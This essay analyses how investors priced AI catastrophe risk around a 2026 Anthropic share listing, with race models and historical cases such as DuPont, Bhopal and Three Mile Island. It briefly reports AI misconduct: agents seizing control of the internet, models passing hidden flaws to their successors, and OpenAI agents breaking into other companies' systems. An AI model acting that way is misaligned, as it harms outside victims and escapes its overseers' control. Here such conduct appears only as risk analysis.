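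In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the prospectus played down the danger. He said that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem. Most news reports instead stressed how extraordinary the warnings were for a company selling shares. Both descriptions are fair. A sentence about human extinction is startling in a prospectus, but a few sentences among 93 pages give an investor little help in judging how likely extinction is.

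The length of the warnings doesn't help investors much either. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. This protects them, because a buyer who loses money will find it harder to sue over a danger that the prospectus described. If investors paid less for shares with longer warnings, they would reward developers for disclosing less.

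Caution can also cost a company money. In February, President Donald Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld that decision in September. Anthropic warned in the filing that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. An investor who read the filing with only profit in mind would have found reasons to want more restraint and reasons to want less.

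### What buyers paid $83 for

Direct Message News pointed out in its headline that investors read about existential risks and bought $81 billion of shares anyway. Buyers could have held any of several beliefs about those risks, so the sale doesn't show that they ignored the warning.

Anyone who wanted to avoid the risk had known about it for months before the warning. On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would describe the end of civilisation to investors. One of the company's employees had just put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at more than 10%. Lauricella's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, also published before the filing, discussed the danger of models going rogue with an analyst at the data company PitchBook.

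The filing also disclosed Anthropic's revenue, losses, computing contracts and a class of shares that gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Even if Anthropic's shares had already been trading on 26 October, an event study could not have separated the effect of the catastrophe passages from that of the other disclosures.

The price alone also doesn't reveal whether buyers allowed for a catastrophe. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is between 0.5% and 1.4% a year if investors spread it evenly over 20 years. If that yearly risk, δ, continues indefinitely, the formula D/(r + δ − g) reduces the value of a share with an r − g of 4% by 12% at Amodei's lower figure and 26% at his higher one. A buyer who believed the higher figure and thought Anthropic would be worth $113 a share without any danger of extinction would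 therefore have paid $83, the same as a buyer who thought it was worth $83 and never considered extinction.

| Chance of extinction over 20 years | Yearly risk | Value without the risk that would justify paying $83 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | $83 |
| 10% | 0.5% | $94 |
| 25% | 1.4% | $113 |

One could tell these buyers apart only by knowing what Anthropic would be worth without the risk, and professional estimates vary far too much for that. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists analysts' price targets, including $135 from Wolfe Research and $300 from Arete Research. The gap between these two targets is much larger than the whole allowance for extinction in the table.

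The yield on Anthropic's debt gives a rough upper limit on the chance lenders saw of a disaster that would ruin the company but leave the government able to pay its debts. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's junior debt, which it would repay only after its other loans, seemed to be trading at a yield of around 8.5%, while ten-year government bonds yielded about 5%. If the two kinds of debt ran for similar periods, lenders were getting an extra 3.5 percentage points for lending to Anthropic. That would cover a yearly risk of about 3% that a disaster left them with nothing. Lenders also want compensation for ordinary business failure, so they probably thought such a disaster was much less likely than that.

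This calculation can't include extinction. As Mowshowitz remarked, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically if AI kills everyone.

### Who set the price

After publishing the filing, Anthropic announced a price range of $70 to $78 a share, then raised the price to $83 because demand was strong. But the buyers may not represent what investors in general believe. The 980 million shares on offer were only about 5% to 8% of the company, depending on how one counts the rest.

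With so few shares available, optimists can set the price. Suppose a hundred investors each want one share, but only ten shares are for sale. Ten investors think the danger is negligible and would pay $120, while the other ninety take it seriously and would pay $60. The ten optimists buy all the shares at close to $120, even though nine in ten investors think this is too much. The pessimists could short the stock, but as with any bet on catastrophe, they could not collect if the worst happened.

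Some buyers also had reasons to invest that did not depend on how dangerous they thought AI was. Index funds have to buy whatever joins the index they copy. Intropic, which analyses index changes, estimated that they would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to companies including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft. These companies sell chips or computing capacity to AI developers, so they may get part of their money back as revenue. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, thought some buyers did not want to miss a rare opportunity.

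The doubters were mostly worried about money. One told The Korea Times that he did not like overpaying for market sentiment, and another called Anthropic "a one-trick pony" that had to make a profit soon. Neither mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that investors were not focused on that risk, because people asked about a share sale may naturally talk about profits.

### Trading after the debut

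Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Large first-day gains are common because banks often price new shares low to make sure they sell. This gain was notable mainly because American indexes fell to seven-month lows that day over worries about the outlook for AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Other news |
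|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | American indexes at seven-month lows |
| 24–25 November | Fell below $83 and touched $73.85 | Renewed sell-off in AI shares |
| 30 November | Rose 15.9% to $106.45 | Safety delay, entry into share indexes, talk of strong revenue |
| 3 December | Reached a record $122.18 | Support for new encryption standards |

The fall below $83 seems to reflect a wider sell-off in technology shares rather than buyers' second thoughts about the warnings. On the morning of 25 November, Anthropic was down 4% and the Nasdaq Composite index was down 4.1%, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026). If Anthropic's shares normally move one for one with that index, the abnormal return was close to zero. CoreWeave fell 10% and the memory-chip maker Micron fell 9%. Two days earlier, markets had jumped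 after Nvidia brought Huang back as chief executive.

AI shares had been unsettled for weeks. The Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that shares in companies that depend on data-centre construction fell sharply on 5 November. Investors worried that the industry was borrowing and spending more than its profits would justify. The November elections also gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from 2027, which made stricter rules on AI more likely. Such rules could both lower developers' profits and reduce the danger, so even a clear fall in their shares after the vote would not have shown whether investors thought the danger had grown or shrunk.

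The effect of interest rates on share prices is especially hard to separate from that of extinction risk, because the discount rate r and the yearly extinction risk δ have the same effect in the formula D/(r + δ − g). On 12 November the ten-year government bond yield rose from 4.98% to 5.03%, an unremarkable change. If r rose by the same 0.05 percentage points, a share with r − g at 4% would lose 1.2% of its value. An extra extinction risk of 0.05% a year would cause the same loss, so nobody could tell from share prices alone which had happened.

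### A safety delay and a 16% rise

On 30 November, less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic delayed work on its next model, saying it needed the time to reach its safety goals. It moved *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei also published an essay with five principles for an AI law. He wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before newly trained models could help build their successors, and Anthropic promised to wait 14 days in the meantime, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

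Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the company's value. Investors may have been rewarding the company for being careful, but *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions rumours of strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. The shares were also joining MSCI's global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy them.

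The timing suggests that the delay caused at most part of the rise. MarketBeat had already listed the delay among the day's news, and classed it as neutral, when the shares stood at $98.85. The shares then gained another 7.7% by the close. Traders usually react to a simple announcement within minutes, so something else probably drove the later rise. Purchases by index funds are a good candidate, because these funds prefer to buy close to when a share joins the index. About 377 million shares changed hands during the day, equal to well over a third of the number in the public offer.

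A six-week delay should also cost shareholders less than it might seem. If every payment Anthropic will ever make to them arrived six weeks late, the company would lose just under 1% of its value, or about $11 billion, at a discount rate of 8%. Shareholders would break even if the extra work cut the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.9 percentage points. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime. But the share might typically move by 4% in a day, four times the loss from the delay, so investors could have disliked the delay and the price would still have risen sharply on the other news.

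## Do short horizons and the race between developers make investors reward speed?

The estimate that a six-week delay would cost Anthropic's shareholders about 1% depends on the assumptions that investors and managers give distant profits their proper weight and that no competitor gains from the delay. Critics of stock markets have long doubted the first assumption, and Anthropic's prospectus gives reasons to doubt the second.

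### How accurate prices can make managers short-sighted

Managers often complain that the stock market forces them to think about the next quarter. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice the future even if investors see through them. Economists used to argue that an efficient market would prevent this, because investors would notice the sacrifice and the share price would fall at once.

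In his model, a company can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by cutting back on customer service. Investors see the earnings but not the cut. Because good earnings this year usually mean good earnings later, they raise their forecasts, which benefits managers who plan to sell some shares at today's price. Investors know that managers have this incentive, so they subtract the boost they expect from reported earnings. If a manager didn't boost earnings, investors would still subtract the expected boost and undervalue the company. So every manager boosts earnings, even though this doesn't mislead investors and the companies lose money.

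Suppose that managers will sell a fraction k of their shares at this year's price, and that an extra dollar of earnings leads investors to expect a dollars more in every later year. If shareholders require a return of r, the lowest return at which managers will make a hidden investment is

(1 + r)/(1 − k) × (1 + k × a/r) − 1

Managers who sell nothing accept any investment that returns more than r, as shareholders would want. The table uses an r of 8%.

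| Fraction of their shares that managers will sell | Current earnings tell investors nothing (a = 0) | An extra dollar adds 20 cents a year to forecasts (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 28% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |

Selling only a twentieth of their shares could lead managers to turn down an investment that would earn 20% a year. The fraction sold, k, can also stand for the chance of a takeover, which would force managers to sell at the current price, or for the company's need to raise money by issuing shares.

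The effect applies only to spending that outsiders cannot tell apart from ordinary costs. Investors can see a new data centre, but they can't easily see whether a developer gave its safety testers three weeks or six, or whether it moved its best researchers from safety to products. If such a cut allows an earlier release, the revenue arrives this quarter, while the cost appears only if something goes wrong.

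### Do listed companies really neglect the future?

John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared American listed companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts. But companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ in ways that size and industry don't capture.

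Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Allen Huang instead studied the pay of chief executives, who often receive shares that they may not sell for several years. When more of these shares were about to become saleable, the company was more likely to buy back its own stock or announce an acquisition. The more shares were becoming saleable, the worse the company's returns were in the two to four years after the buyback or acquisition. Pay packages usually specify years in advance when the shares can be sold, so the executive's view of the company's current prospects is unlikely to explain the pattern.

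Managers also admit to the behaviour. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified, and gave up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. In the best known, by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, about 80% of financial executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target. Of these, maintenance is probably most like safety work at an AI developer, because skipping it does no visible damage at first.

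The legal scholar Mark Roe thinks the alarm is exaggerated. He argues that if stock markets were depriving the American economy of long-term investment, companies should be spending less on research, yet research spending has grown faster than the economy. Investors have also valued very highly companies such as Amazon that spent years making little or no profit. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, which Stein co-wrote, adds that even traders who hold a share very briefly benefit when the company makes a good long-term investment, because the price rises as soon as other investors hear about it.

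Roe's evidence is persuasive about the economy as a whole but less informative about safety testing. Companies report research spending separately in their accounts, so it is among the investments least likely to suffer from the problem Stein described. A developer could double its research budget while halving the part that goes to testing. Stein also warned against taking comfort from share prices that rise when companies announce new investments, because if managers accept only projects that return more than 28%, any project they announce is very good news.

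### Distant profits and nearby dangers

Buyers of AI shares do not look impatient. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its early-December value of $1.63 trillion was about 24 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Before the listing, the owners based their hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue in 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish account of the draft prospectus.

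The people giving the warnings also don't think a catastrophe is far away. In September, Amodei warned that AI might be only six to twelve months away from being able to seize control of the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). An investor who believed him and was waiting for profits in 2028 would face that danger first. So if AI shares don't reflect the risk of catastrophe, short horizons are a poor explanation. A better one is that investors don't believe the warnings, or that it is hard to profit from correctly predicting a catastrophe.

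Even patient investors have to forecast from recent news, which is enough for Stein's problem to arise. He thought start-ups would feel less pressure than mature companies because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. Investors probably learn more about Anthropic's future from its revenue growth. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that its quarterly growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and that the valuation investors expected fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.5 trillion. That fall was more than 40 times the roughly $11 billion in extra revenue that another quarter of 145% growth would have brought in.

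Slower growth can't explain the whole fall, because the industry's leaders had also called for a slowdown in the meantime. The commentator Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by only about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue, but he adds that people already knew its models had lost ground to competitors. Managers who think one weak quarter could cost their shareholders even $100 billion have a strong reason to finish the next model before the quarter ends.

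### When harm pays even for patient owners

Owners who care about profits 30 years away may still gain from harming people if the victims take long enough to find out. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents to reconstruct a decision that executives at the chemical company DuPont made in 1984. DuPont made the non-stick coating Teflon with a chemical called PFOA at a plant in West Virginia. Its scientists already knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and accumulated in human blood. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains and found PFOA in it.

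The executives could have stopped using the chemical or burned the emissions in an incinerator, but they carried on as before and more than doubled production.

| Estimate by Shapira and Zingales | Value in 1984 dollars |
|---|---|
| Profits from continuing to use PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of people living nearby | at least $369 million |
| Legal penalties that DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |
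| Building and running an incinerator | $18.8 million |

The figure for harm is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people most exposed, and leaves out environmental damage and survivors' suffering. Even so, the incinerator would have been well worth buying for society as a whole. For DuPont's shareholders, it was worth buying only if the chance of paying the penalties was above 18.8/100, or about 19%.

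DuPont's penalties came to more than $1.1 billion in the dollars of the time, but it paid most of that in 2017, 33 years after the decision, and nearly all the rest in 2005. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments at 9.8% a year, the return on short-term government debt in 1984, which makes the $670 million settlement of 2017 worth only about $31 million in 1984. If DuPont had paid the whole bill within five years, it would have been worth about $700 million, and the incinerator would have paid for itself at any chance of detection above 3%. Even far-sighted owners could prefer pollution, because $31 million put into government debt in 1984 and reinvested at the same rate would have grown enough to pay the settlement.

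Was the chance of detection below 19%? Shapira and Zingales think so, because DuPont's eventual punishment depended on several pieces of bad luck for the company:

- The victims' lawyer, Robert Bilott, had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.
- DuPont's staff had not yet realised that opponents in court could obtain their personal emails from the company's servers.
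- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on an unprecedented health study of about 65,000 people, which led to proof that PFOA was linked to disease.

If the four events were independent and each had an even chance of happening, all four would happen only about 6% of the time. This probably understates the chance of detection, because it covers only one route to discovery and the victims might have found another. A better reason to believe the estimate is that American chemical companies were hiding a great deal at the time. When the environmental regulator offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000 of them, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

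The delay protected the executives as well as the shareholders. By the time the press reported the story, those involved in the 1984 decision had died, retired or moved on, and the newspapers didn't mention them. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for a reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and uncertain.

Many AI accidents would be easier to notice than PFOA. A hospital whose systems stop working will look for the cause that day. But Anthropic fears that its models could pass flaws on to their successors, and its prospectus, as quoted by CBS News, says these would be "difficult to detect or remediate". A manager who saved money by not looking for such a flaw might have sold their shares long before anyone else found it. In 1991, DuPont's executives similarly refused their scientists' request for money to study PFOA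 further.

Shapira and Zingales suggest changing the rules on the interest that courts add to damages. If interest ran from the year of the harmful decision, at the rate the company could have earned on the money, delay would no longer make the penalty cheaper. This would help with harms that emerge slowly, such as those from a slow-acting poison, but not with a disaster that left no courts to award damages.

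### Why careful developers might cut corners

DuPont could have bought its incinerator without losing customers to a competitor, but an AI developer that moves computing power and money from capabilities to safety risks letting a faster rival reach the market first. Friedman argues that the first company to sell a highly capable general-purpose model might gain a large share of the market, easier access to capital and even geopolitical influence. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant".

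*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the *enmity* between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

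Suppose everybody knows that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to lower its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore stay in front only by keeping its safety at or below the level where these are equal, which is

s = Δ/e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce the chance to 60%.

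In the model, danger generally rises with more teams and more enmity. It also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which surprised the model's designers. A stock market listing may therefore have a drawback for AI companies, since investors want regular evidence of progress and competitors can read it too. The model leaves out a lot, including customers, lawsuits and the possibility of several winners, but its idea of enmity describes shareholders quite well. Someone who owns shares only in the losing company gets nothing from the winner's success, so in purely financial terms their enmity, e, is close to 1.

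In a hypothetical race between two companies, the winner will be worth $5 trillion and a company that doesn't win will be worth nothing. If both take full safety measures, each has a 40% chance of winning, and there is a 20% chance that neither wins. Each company is therefore worth 0.4 × $5 trillion, or $2 trillion.

Now one company cuts its safety measures. Its chance of winning rises to 50% and its rival's falls to 30%, but the cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster that would destroy both. The company that cut is worth

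0.50 × 0.99 × 5 = 2.475

or about $2.48 trillion. If the rival does the same, each is back at a 40% chance of winning, with two points of added risk, and is worth 0.40 × 0.98 × 5 = $1.96 trillion.

| Value of company A | B keeps its safety measures | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safety measures | $2.00 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| A cuts them | $2.48 trillion | $1.96 trillion |

A is worth more if it cuts, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both cut and end up worth 2% less than when they started. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

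Share prices would encourage the first cut in safety measures. If investors learned that A had dropped its measures and did not expect B to follow, A's shares would rise by 24% and B's would fall by 26%. B's shares would then rise by 32% when it followed. An event study of either announcement would appear to show that investors reward carelessness, although both companies' shares would finish below where they began. Investors who foresaw B's response would mark both companies down by 2% as soon as A moved. As with Stein's managers, correct prices would not remove the incentive, because each company would still be better off cutting than being the only one that did not.

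In this example, the companies prefer to keep their safety measures only if each cut adds more than 20 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Even if the disaster were human extinction, shareholders would count each added point only as a 1% loss in the value of their shares.

Each company would gain $40 billion if both were held to full safety measures. So shareholders who would punish their own company for slowing down alone might still welcome a law that slowed every company.

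### Do prices punish developers that fall behind?

The example assumes that investors care a lot about who is ahead. Alphabet's share price on 8 February 2023 suggests that they do. It fell by almost 8%, wiping out about $100 billion of market value, after journalists noticed that an advertisement for Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, contained a false claim about a space telescope. The error hurt nobody and could hardly explain such a large fall by itself. Microsoft had demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and investors seem to have taken the mistake as a sign that Google was losing.

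A price fall like this 8% drop is ambiguous to managers. Investors may have been worried that Google's product was unreliable, which managers can address by testing more, or that a rival was ahead, which they can address by testing less. A slower launch might have caught the error, but Google didn't appear to treat the fall as a penalty for haste. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, and its chief executive said the merger would speed up progress. The fall can't be shown to have caused that decision, because Google was already worried about ChatGPT.

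Meta's shares rose in the September sell-off when the industry's leaders proposed a slowdown, which is a similar hint. One analyst thought Meta could use the time to catch up.

### What Anthropic told investors about its rivals

Anthropic's prospectus describes most of the conditions in the two-company example. The company said its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models. It acknowledged that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also reports a warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, which would leave dangers that Anthropic's caution could not remove. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race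 to more autonomous AI".

Anthropic's sales figures help to explain the hurry. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, so they could leave quickly if a competitor released something better. TechCentral.ie also cites a Morningstar estimate that the price of a fixed amount of AI work of constant quality had fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents by late October 2026.

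At that rate, prices halve roughly every four months. If the trend continued, a model that reached the market six weeks late would sell for about 20% less than it would have on time, a far bigger loss than the 1% from interest alone. This estimate overstates the loss for a developer whose new model can do things no other model can, because that developer sets its own price for a while. It is about right for a developer whose rivals release an equally good model in the meantime.

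Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a refusal to pause alone. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but it wants any general slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reads Anthropic's central plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems build better AI systems, which Amodei has described as the activity most in need of restraint. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

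Anthropic released a new flagship model, Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei published his September essay. The company explained that he had mainly meant future models that could fully automate AI research, for which today's safeguards would not be enough. This position is coherent, but it is also the one that costs the company least in current sales.

### The pledge on listing day

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote, in a message quoted by the Hindustan Times. He said the money from the share sale would strengthen that resolve.

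The founders' voting control makes the promise more believable than it would be at an ordinary company. The trust that elects most of the directors also makes it more believable, because its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Investors who disliked a delay could not replace Amodei, and no hostile buyer could take over the company. In Stein's terms, this removes one source of pressure to support today's share price.

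Anthropic also has enough cash to go for some time without selling new shares. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing brought in another $79.4 billion. But since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. Its cash would cover about half of that. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders, whom the founders can't control with their votes.

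The delay that Anthropic announced less than two weeks later is the best evidence so far that Amodei meant what he said. The company acted alone, and it postponed the training of a new model, which is a bigger sacrifice than postponing a press release. But the delay didn't test the company much, because the shares rose that day and the delay was too short for any competitor to gain much. A promise to resist business pressure will be harder to keep when a rival has a clearly better model and revenue is falling.

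### Why the leader might still prefer caution

The two-company example favours haste by assuming that a disaster would hurt both companies equally. Many accidents would hurt only the company that caused them. Suppose a company that cuts safety also risks a scandal that would drive away all its customers and leave its rival unharmed. If the chance of this scandal is above 19%, the company is worth less than $2 trillion after the cut, so its shareholders would rather keep the safety measures. A scandal that cost the company only half its value would have to be twice as likely to have the same effect.

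Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, thinks investors should worry about this kind of loss. He told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and safe systems, but also that its safety work takes a lot of resources and has an uncertain return.

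Spending at Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different AI models, gives this view some support. Open-weight models, which usually cost less, handled more than half of the text on Vercel in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money. Customers were clearly willing to pay extra, though we can't tell from the figures whether they were paying for reliability or raw ability. Even if they were paying for reliability, a model that writes code reliably can also be dangerously good at designing weapons.

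Developers have sometimes chosen caution even when it visibly set them back. In late September, OpenAI held back a new model after it performed poorly in safety evaluations. The race model alone would not predict that. But OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems two months earlier, and another accident might have led to lawsuits or a government order to stop. A developer with a clean record might have released the model.

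A company that is ahead also has less reason to cut safety. Suppose that cutting safety adds ten percentage points to any company's chance of winning the $5 trillion. A company with a 10% chance would double its expected value, so it would accept up to a 50% risk of disaster in exchange. A leader with a 60% chance has more to lose and would raise its expected value by only a sixth, so it would refuse any risk above 14%. This agrees with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result that a long lead increases safety.

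But no developer seems to have a long lead. No model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Anthropic's six-week delay used up roughly a third of that lead.

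## When have investors made dangerous industries more careful?

Chemical makers, electric utilities and oil companies competed for investors' money long before AI developers did, and some of their accidents killed people who had no dealings with them. Lawmakers and regulators usually reacted to the same disasters as investors, so a company that became safer afterwards may have been responding to the government rather than to its share price.

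### Union Carbide after Bhopal

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The leak caused about 4,000 deaths and 200,000 injuries, according to *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994).

*Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) found that Union Carbide's shares lost about a third of their value within two weeks of the disaster, after adjusting for the market. They were still down 26% after 20 trading days. Companies that used similar chemicals lost at most 2.7% and other chemical companies at most 1.7%, and both groups had fully recovered by the twentieth day.

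Blacconiere and Patten also found a significant fall in the share prices of Union Carbide's competitors. The fall was smaller for companies whose financial reports had disclosed more about their environmental record, perhaps because investors expected stricter rules and thought these companies were better prepared for them. But if the falls disappeared within a month, as Kalra and colleagues found, they gave the competitors' managers little reason to spend money on safety.

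In 1989 Union Carbide agreed to pay the Indian government $470 million to settle claims over the Bhopal gas leak, or roughly $2,300 for each person killed or injured. The government had claimed about $3 billion, and Union Carbide's shares rose on news of the settlement. The company had been worth about $3.4 billion before the leak, and its shares then fell 26%. Shareholders therefore lost nearly $900 million, almost twice the settlement. Many investors had probably feared what an American jury might award, but in 1986 an American judge sent the victims' claims to India.

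The low share price attracted a takeover bid from the chemical company GAF in December 1985. In theory, takeovers are one way investors replace careless managers. Union Carbide fought off the bid by borrowing heavily to buy back more than half its shares, and then sold its battery and household-goods businesses. This moved money from the company to its shareholders while the victims were still waiting for compensation. An Indian court briefly blocked further asset sales, until Union Carbide promised to keep $3 billion of assets available.

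There is little evidence that the fall in its share price made Union Carbide much safer. In August 1985 its plant in Institute, West Virginia, leaked another toxic chemical and sent more than 100 people to hospital. One leak doesn't prove that the company had made no effort to improve. Together with the Bhopal disaster, it helped persuade Congress to act.

### Publishing the figures for toxic releases

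In 1986, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Factories with at least ten employees had to report their releases each year if they made or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Because the law did not require them to release less, it offers an unusually good test of whether information alone can lead investors to discipline companies.

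In June 1989, the US government first published the Toxics Release Inventory, which lists companies' releases of toxic chemicals. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, a statistically significant fall. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

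This is close to the full sequence from harm to caution. Reported releases nationwide fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the government's environmental agency called the inventory one of its most cost-effective tools. However, the companies with the largest price falls may also have received the most attention from newspapers, neighbours and state officials, which would have given them reasons to cut emissions besides their share price.

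Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, tested other explanations using data on individual oil refineries. Refineries became much cleaner after 1987, but toxic releases fell most at refineries that spent more to control ordinary air pollution, which the law already limited. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had their own targets for toxic releases. Bui concluded that much of the improvement was a by-product of conventional regulation, and that the inventory probably helped mainly by giving state and local governments information they could use.

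She also found a flaw in the earlier share-price studies. Every company had the same event date, so other news that day could have moved many of their shares together. Suppose a typical company's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%. The standard deviation of the average for 100 companies is only 0.2% if their returns are independent, but about 0.66% if each pair has a correlation of 0.1. An average fall of 0.5% would look like strong evidence in the first case and like chance in the second. When Bui corrected for this correlation among oil companies, their abnormal returns were no longer significant.

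Bui's results cover only one industry, and oil companies' share prices may react especially little to news about toxic releases because the oil price affects them much more. She cites a study of chemical companies by Madhu Khanna and colleagues, who found that investors reacted more in later years, once they could compare a company's new figures with its old ones. Companies whose shares fell then released less at their own plants. They also sent more waste elsewhere, which may reduce the harm or only move it.

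The figures were also hard to trust, because companies reported their own releases and outsiders could hardly check them. Many people considered the first year's data unreliable. A factory could have looked cleaner just by changing how it estimated its releases.

Voluntary promises did less to make companies careful. After Bhopal, the American chemical industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspectors. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving more slowly than comparable companies outside it.

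### Did investors stop the building of reactors?

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident injured nobody, according to *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis 2011), but it nearly ruined the plant's owner, General Public Utilities. The company had to buy expensive electricity to replace the plant's output, and faced a bill of $500 million to $600 million for cleanup and repairs, according to GAO (1980), Congress's audit office.

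*The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* (Linke and Zumwalt, 1980) found that shares in the plant's owner fell by about half after the nuclear accident. The accident destroyed an expensive reactor that the shareholders owned, and most of their loss had little to do with harm to outsiders. They would therefore have had good reason to prevent the accident even if nobody could sue. An AI model that helps a criminal or breaks into a hospital's computers usually still works afterwards, so its developer loses money only if courts, customers or governments impose a cost.

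Shares in other utilities with reactors also fell quickly, but within six to eight weeks they were again moving much as before relative to shares in utilities without reactors. Their β did not change significantly. Linke and Zumwalt attribute this to diversification, since investors who own hundreds of companies need not demand a higher return from those that run reactors.

Lenders were more worried. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, found that the extra yield on utilities' bonds rose across the industry, and rose more for companies with reactors. The increase depended on whether a company had any nuclear plants, not on how many, so a utility that already owned one reactor would not have paid a higher premium of this kind for building another.

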